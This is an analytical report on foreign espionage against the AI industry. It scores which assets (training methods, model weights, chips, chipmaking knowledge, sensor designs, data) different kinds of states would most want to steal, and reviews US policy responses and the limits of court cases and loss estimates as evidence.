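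The figures also count approaches, many of which fail. A foreign collector can send the same email to 500 companies, while one engineer who copies 3,600 files may never trigger a report of suspicious contact. The agency recorded 5.4 million completed training courses in a year, and better-trained staff report more, so the numbers can rise without any increase in spying. Companies without classified work, including most makers of cars and household robots, do not have to report.

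### Foreign-made sensors that may collect data

A state may not need to steal a sensor's secrets if its own companies' sensors are already in the country it wants to spy on. A modern car films the streets it drives through and has a mobile connection to its maker. China's military barred Tesla cars from its compounds in 2021 because of this risk. Elon Musk replied that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy.

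The US Commerce Department issued its own rule on connected passenger vehicles in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, carmakers may not use software for communications or automated driving from companies with ties to China or Russia. The ban extends to these companies' communications hardware from model year 2030. The rule also bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new cars with these systems in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

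The rule deliberately excludes parts used only for lidar, radar or video sensing from its definition of communications equipment. This makes sense if the main danger is spying, because a sensor without a radio can only pass its data to the car's computer, and something else has to send the data abroad.

Much of that data would also be too large to send unnoticed. A lidar that records a million points a second at 12 bytes each produces about 43 gigabytes an hour. The car's position, stored once a second in 20 bytes, takes up only 72 kilobytes an hour, and a spy may learn more from it, such as which driver parks at a military base every morning.

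In January 2024 the Pentagon put Hesai, a Shanghai company that is one of the world's largest lidar makers, on a list of companies with alleged links to China's military. Hesai sued in May. It said that it had no ties to the military and that its products could neither store images nor transmit data wirelessly. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing because he found enough evidence that the company contributed to China's defence industry. The law did not require evidence that Hesai's lidar had been used for spying, and he made no such finding.

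Hesai's answer is about the lidar as a separate device, but critics, including the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, worry more about what it could do inside a larger system. China can legally compel its companies to help its intelligence services, and a software update might add a hidden function. For example, a lidar could be used for sabotage without sending any data, if it were programmed to stop reporting obstacles on a certain date or after receiving a certain signal. There is no public evidence that Hesai has done this, and a company that did would risk losing its foreign customers.

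There is less doubt that robots and drones can send data out, because many of them connect to the internet by design. In September 2025 the security firm Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 robot sent data about its sensors and condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, with some exceptions, which keeps them off the American market. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates that market, denies spying and had already stopped American customers from uploading flight records to its servers. Its existing drones can stay in use.

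## Which assets a state would most want

Baker wanted officials to draw a "heat map" of AI, showing which assets they most need to protect. Which assets those are depends on the state trying to steal them. A state with good laboratories but too few advanced chips would most want to learn how to make chips, although stolen training methods would probably benefit it sooner. A state with little AI industry of its own would most want model weights. A state preparing for war would most want to know what its enemy's sensors cannot detect.

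### Baker's heat map

For each asset, the map would record how vulnerable it is, how well its owner has reduced the risk, and what gaps remain. An entry for model weights might note that copies have to run on machines connected to customers, that developers restrict who can reach them, and that the reported protection still would not stop an ordinary state operation. Even this entry would be uncertain, because RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA* reports that, according to Anthropic, the ratings behind it came from RAND, which has no access to Anthropic's systems.

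Officials also have to work out what the adversary thinks he needs to steal, and Baker warned that they can never be certain whether their view of what he needs is more accurate than his. A mistake can waste a lot of money. Suppose a thief can make one attempt. He values a model's weights at 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of getting them, and he values the developer's methods at 40 and has a 40 per cent chance of getting those. He tries for the weights, because that attempt is worth 20 to him on average and an attempt on the methods is worth 16.

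If the defender spends enough to halve the thief's chance of getting the weights, the thief's expected gain from targeting them falls from 20 to 10. He then targets the methods instead, for an expected gain of 16. If he actually values the methods at 60, he was already targeting them, and the defender's spending does not reduce his expected gain.

### Five tests of a target

Five tests cover most of what makes an asset worth stealing. Each test scores an asset from 1 to 3, and a higher score is better for the thief.

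| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added value | Adds little to what he has | A clear improvement | Relieves his main shortage |
| Copying | He must take every item separately | A copy carries only part of what he needs | One copy serves any number of users |
| Useful life | Under a year | One to five years | More than five years |
| Absorption | Many years, or new factories | A year or two of extra work | Weeks or months with the staff he has |
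| Stealth | Defenders watch it closely | Many thieves succeed and many get caught | Very hard to notice |

The next table scores seven assets for a state with strong laboratories but too few advanced chips, which roughly describes China. The last column multiplies the scores rather than adding them, because a design that nobody can build is nearly worthless no matter how long it would stay useful.

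| Asset | Added value | Copying | Useful life | Absorption | Stealth | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished methods | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Supercomputer designs | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 48 |
| AI chips | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Chipmaking knowledge | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 36 |
| Sensor designs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Model weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Training data | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

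**Added value.** Chips and the knowledge of how to make them score 3 because this state lacks chips. New methods would let its laboratories skip experiments that use scarce chips, and better supercomputer software would get more work out of the chips it has, so both score 2. Stolen weights would give it a better model than its own, but it could not run that model for its whole population. It can buy much of the training data it needs, and sensor designs would not help it train models.

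Weights, methods, training data and supercomputer designs are files or explanations, so a state needs only one copy. Chips are physical, so smugglers have to bring in every one. Files on chipmaking and sensors are as easy to copy as any others, but they leave out much of the experience needed to use them.

**Useful life.** Free models catch up with stolen weights in about four months, published research overtakes secret methods, and training questions that were hard last year become easy. Data centres use a chip for perhaps five years, and supercomputer designs change with each generation of chips. Chipmaking knowledge stays useful longer because factories keep running older processes, and a satellite may carry the same detector for ten years or more.

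**Absorption.** The state's engineers could use weights, methods, data and finished chips within weeks or months. They would have to write their own version of the supercomputer software and learn to make the sensors reliably. Chipmaking knowledge scores 1 because the memory-chip maker CXMT needed about seven years to reach modern production, even though it had former Samsung staff.

**Stealth.** An engineer can give away a method in conversation. A model's weights take up terabytes, developers know they have to guard them, and nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model. The other five assets score 2. Insiders have copied thousands of files about chips, sensors and supercomputers before anyone noticed, and hackers have broken into a data supplier. Smugglers move a great many chips, but the police have caught some of them.

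These scores are judgements, and the order in the middle of the table is not reliable. A laboratory that has run large clusters for years may learn little from Google's designs. Scoring their added value at 1 would cut the product of their scores from 48 to 24. A patient state might not mind spending a decade on chipmaking, and China's work on EUV machines suggests that China is that patient. If such a state scored absorption at 2, chipmaking knowledge would rise from 36 to 72, the highest in the table.

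Multiplying the first three scores gives a rough idea of what an asset would be worth to a state that could get it and use it. Chipmaking knowledge scores highest at 18, followed by supercomputer designs at 12, and nothing else exceeds 6. The last two scores reflect how likely the state is to benefit from the theft. Their product is 9, the maximum, for methods, but only 2 for chipmaking knowledge. A state could sensibly put most of its money into learning to make chips while its spies steal whatever methods they can.

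### How the order changes with the thief

A state with a small AI industry wants a finished system. Model weights relieve its main shortage, so their added value rises to 3. To use them, the state also needs chips, and it may need a year to build a team that can run and adapt the model. It has few people who could use stolen methods or training data, and no factory for chips or sensors, so all of these score 1 for both added value and absorption, as do supercomputer designs.

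The third thief wants only to hide its aircraft and missiles from an enemy's sensors, so it needs to know the sensors' limits. It can copy that information completely and use it without a factory, so sensor designs score 3 on every criterion except stealth. The other assets would add little, except for the images used to train the enemy's recognition software, which reveal the vehicles it has learned to recognise.

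| Asset | Strong laboratories, few chips | Small AI industry | Wants to evade an enemy's sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished methods | 54 | 9 | 27 |
| Supercomputer designs | 48 | 12 | 24 |
| AI chips | 36 | 16 | 12 |
| Chipmaking knowledge | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Sensor designs | 24 | 12 | 162 |
| Model weights | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Training data | 18 | 6 | 36 |

Sensors would still rank first in the last column if any one of their scores were cut to 1. Weights lead the middle column very narrowly, and most states with a small AI industry could use a free model or pay for access instead. Stealing weights makes sense mainly when such a state needs the newest model and cannot let the model's owner see its questions.

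States other than China also spy on AI companies. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that the New York Times found the threat also came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. CSET's *Protecting American Investments in AI* accuses both Russia and China of economic espionage against AI companies. The Gulf states have money and can often buy chips, but they have fewer experienced laboratories, so they are probably closest to the middle column. Russia is at war and may be closer to the last column.

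### Four rival rankings

#### Weights or methods first

RAND put weights first in 2024 because a thief could get the result of a whole training effort in a single theft. It focused mainly on what the owner could lose, which may be much more than the thief gains. A developer that spent a billion dollars on a model could lose its lead even if the thief uses the stolen copy for only four months before replacing it with a free model.

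Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put methods first in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought American companies were then inventing the techniques that would lead to human-level AI. He argued that stealing them could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, and that security was so poor that China would probably succeed.

Aschenbrenner estimated that the efficiency of methods grew by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, a year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes two years, although he expected some breakthroughs to be worth more. China is much less than two years behind. Its best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Even if methods explained the whole gap, closing it would improve efficiency only 1.9 times at Aschenbrenner's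 rate. He is still right that methods are valuable and badly protected, but China seems to be learning or inventing most of them quickly anyway.

RAND and Aschenbrenner disagree less than their rankings suggest, because Aschenbrenner expected weights to become critical once a model could do the work of AI researchers. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also treats methods and weights differently. Its Chinese spies steal methods all the time but expect only one chance to steal the weights, so they have to decide which model to target. A model stolen too early will soon be out of date, but if they wait, the developer may improve its security first.

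A model that could do research would score higher on added value, because it would relieve a shortage of researchers, and on useful life, because it would help the thief build its successor. Scores of 3 for added value and 2 for useful life would raise the product for weights from 18 to 54, the same as for methods. The thief would still need chips to run the model's experiments, so a state with few chips would gain less than one with many.

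#### Compute first

Supporters of chip controls argue that computing power is what China lacks most. 80,000 Hours calls China's AI industry talented but "starved for chips". More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work, but the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

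Another estimate of the ratio is much lower, at five to one. A United Nations report from July 2026 found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. The two estimates probably cover different machines, since a list of large supercomputers leaves out smaller clusters and any that their owners keep secret.

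The measured lag is six and a half months, which can be compared with the lag each ratio implies. Suppose Chinese laboratories had methods as good as the leader's, and the leader's effective compute grew 15- to 30-fold a year. They would be about six or seven months behind with a fifth of the chips, and 10 to 12 months behind with a sixteenth. If the ratio is five, the shortage of chips explains the whole gap, leaving little for stolen methods to close. If it is 16, Chinese models are better than their chips alone would predict, perhaps because their developers distil American models, rent chips abroad or have found methods that suit small budgets.

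The comparison is rough, because several American companies share their country's chips and distilled models may do better on tests than in use. But with either ratio, chips look like the main shortage, which supports the case for controlling them. Chipmaking know-how is a better target for spies than the chips themselves, since American export licences could supply far more chips than smugglers do. Gregory Allen, who used to oversee AI strategy at the US Defense Department, says Chinese spies want semiconductor technology as much as stealth-fighter technology, according to International Business Times' *China's Estimated 600,000-Strong Spy Machine Targets Chips and AI*.

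#### Data first

In 2018 Baker thought AI's dependence on large amounts of data might be one of the most important things for counterintelligence officials to know, because it helped show what adversaries would want. He urged leaders to protect the whole ecosystem, "especially Big Data systems", though he did not rank the assets. He feared that China could reach human-level AI first by collecting American data. He had in mind systems that learned narrow tasks, where whoever had more examples usually had the better system.

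The next part of the series, *Counterintelligence Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Baker, 2018), offered the equation "AI + Big Data + High-Speed Computing = Power." Baker used "power" to mean the ability to understand people, predict their behaviour and manipulate them. A foreign intelligence service that knew the normal patterns of behaviour in an American city might notice the unusual movements of an FBI surveillance team, and might also identify the FBI's human sources. China could then choose when to carry out an important operation in Washington or Silicon Valley.

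This is a strong argument for protecting personal data, but it has little bearing on training data. Recorded Future (2025) thought the United States probably still had an advantage in high-quality training data, though it called access to such data increasingly contested. Since then, Chinese developers have been buying some of this data from American suppliers. Today, data would be the top target mainly for a state that wants to spy on people or needs recordings nobody will sell, such as battlefield footage.

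### What the US government says it wants to protect

No public US document ranks these assets. The closest to an official list is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued in June 2026. It defines an "AI technology stack" as hardware such as chips, servers and networks; data pipelines and labelling systems; models; security measures; and applications. The list leaves out sensors, skilled people and training methods.

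Trump also ordered defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and improve the security of data centres. The offer to vet staff suggests that officials worry about insiders, even though the stack does not include people. Distillation is the only kind of theft the memorandum names. A classified annex may go into more detail.

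NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum by President Biden that NSPM-11 replaced, came closer to a ranking. It singled out "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would greatly reduce the cost of recreating or using a model. Weights were the main example, and training data and code were included in some cases. Biden also told the intelligence agencies to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list how foreign actors might disrupt or compromise them. Such a list would be close to Baker's heat map, but the agencies have not published one.

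In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aimed to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The assessment lists China's strengths as a large pool of talent, extensive datasets, government funding and a growing number of foreign partnerships, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Advanced chips are not on that list. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the document as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced semiconductors as the main components of national power.

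Official lists of the technologies that spies want can change a great deal within a few years. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011) predicted which American technologies foreign collectors would want most. It named information and communications technology, military ships and drones, clean energy and medicine, along with business information about scarce resources and negotiations. It did not list AI as a separate category. The prediction about drones has held up well, but an agency that allocated its staff by that list might have assigned no one to watch AI laboratories.

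The US government's actions do not always match its stated priorities. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In September, the authorities called Chinese distillation "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Yet the administration has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint Justice and Commerce Department effort that had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024.

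The White House answers that counterintelligence arrests rose by 42 per cent in 2025, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*. That figure covers all counterintelligence work, so it does not show whether AI companies are safer. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people from the US intelligence agencies to protect themselves.

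### Why court cases are a poor guide to what spies want

A case reaches court only if someone notices the theft, identifies the thief and can arrest him. Suppose insiders and foreign hackers each commit 100 thefts. Victims notice 30 per cent of the insider thefts, investigators identify the thief in 80 per cent of those, and police can arrest half of the thieves identified. That produces 12 court cases. If the shares for hackers are 10, 20 and 2 per cent, the expected number of cases is 0.04, so the public would probably never hear of one, even though both groups stole equally often.

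The known cases therefore overstate the share of thefts in which an employee copies files before leaving, because company logs record the copying. They also overstate the share that involve smuggling, which leaves shipping papers, and understate the share that involve hacking from abroad or an engineer explaining a method in conversation. The small number of prosecutions over stolen training methods is very weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

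Victims of espionage often do not report it. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive found that many companies learned of a theft only years later, and that those that did know feared reporting it would upset investors and customers. Some did not want to accuse a foreign government whose market they hoped to enter. In 2011, American companies had no general legal duty to report such losses. Listed companies have had to disclose serious computer intrusions since 2023, but many AI developers and their suppliers are not listed.

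Investigators also find more espionage where they look for it. Six of the seven cases decided under the Economic Espionage Act in fiscal year 2010 had a link to China. China was probably the most active collector, as the counterintelligence office judged at the time. But the office also said that some allies used their access to American institutions to gather secrets, mostly by drawing people out in conversation, which rarely leads to a trial.

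Failed approaches seldom become cases either. Key4biz describes how a woman started talking to a Google AI engineer in a New York gym in 2026. She claimed to come from a town near his and to share his love of climbing, then turned up near his hotel the next day. Google's security team told him she was very probably a spy. One team member said suspected "honey traps", in which a spy seduces or befriends a target, had almost doubled in a year and many were aimed at the AI division. This is one company's impression, and staff may report more attempts now that newspapers write about them, but it fits the idea that spies value what engineers know.

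### Why loss estimates are unreliable

If anyone could measure what each theft cost, the figures might show which assets matter most. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive found that academic estimates of America's yearly losses from economic espionage ranged from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, a range it called meaninglessly wide. The upper figure is about equal to the $398 billion the country spent on research and development in 2008.

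Companies and courts value stolen secrets in different ways. One large industrial company told the office that it added up what the work had cost, including salaries and supplies. This method is easy to check but ignores lost sales. Civil courts often estimate the profits or licence fees that the owner will miss, which accounts for future losses but depends on guesses about the market. The paint maker Valspar estimated that the formulas one employee stole were worth $20 million, about an eighth of its profits that year, although he was arrested before he could use them in his new job in China.

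AI makes these problems worse. If someone stole the weights of a model that a developer had spent $1 billion on, the first method would put the loss at $1 billion. The second might put it at almost nothing if the thief used the copy only inside an intelligence service, because the developer would lose no customers. Neither method counts the damage to national security, which could still be large. Some stolen information also has no market price. The counterintelligence office's example was talking points for a meeting with foreign officials, which are close to what prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer recorded.

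### Espionage against Chinese AI

China's Ministry of State Security also tells the public what foreign spies want. In WeChat posts since 2023, it has accused them of going after rare earths, precise maps, weather readings and biometric data such as iris scans. In October 2025 it said that the US National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time. These posts are mainly meant to make citizens more watchful, so they favour threats that an ordinary person might notice. They are no more representative of foreign espionage than American court cases are.

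The minister, Chen Yixin, wrote an article about AI in September 2026. The passages that Mint quotes concern the Communist Party's hold on power, not theft. He wrote that advances in machine learning were "directly threatening our political security, system security and ideological security". A ministry with this concern may value AI as much for watching China's own population as for competing with American companies.

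The best-documented American operation against a Chinese technology company targeted Huawei. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which The New York Times and Der Spiegel published in March 2014, show that the NSA entered servers at Huawei's headquarters, read executives' emails and obtained the source code of some products. The agency wanted to know whether Huawei had ties to China's military. It also wanted to learn how Huawei's equipment worked so that it could spy on other countries that bought it.

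In December 2024 China's national computer emergency centre accused an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two more organisations, one that designs advanced materials and one that works on smart energy and digital information. The attribution rests on the centre's word, much as the American advisory on distillation rests on the word of the agencies that wrote it.

The United States has long distinguished between spying for national security and stealing secrets to help its own companies. A 2014 directive by President Obama allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its allies. NSPM-11 makes that distinction less clear. In it, Trump tells the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies "across the AI technology stack" that threaten national security,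 economic security or "strategic competitiveness". The memorandum does not authorise agencies to pass secrets to American companies, but officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Chinese laboratories are targets.

By the five tests, the United States would gain little from most of what those laboratories own. Anyone can download the weights of many leading Chinese models, their developers often publish their methods, and American companies have more and better chips. The United States would gain more from learning how many chips Chinese factories can really make, how close the EUV project is to working, and what China's military does with AI. The memorandum covers these interests too, by calling for intelligence on foreign uses of AI and on foreign AI policy.
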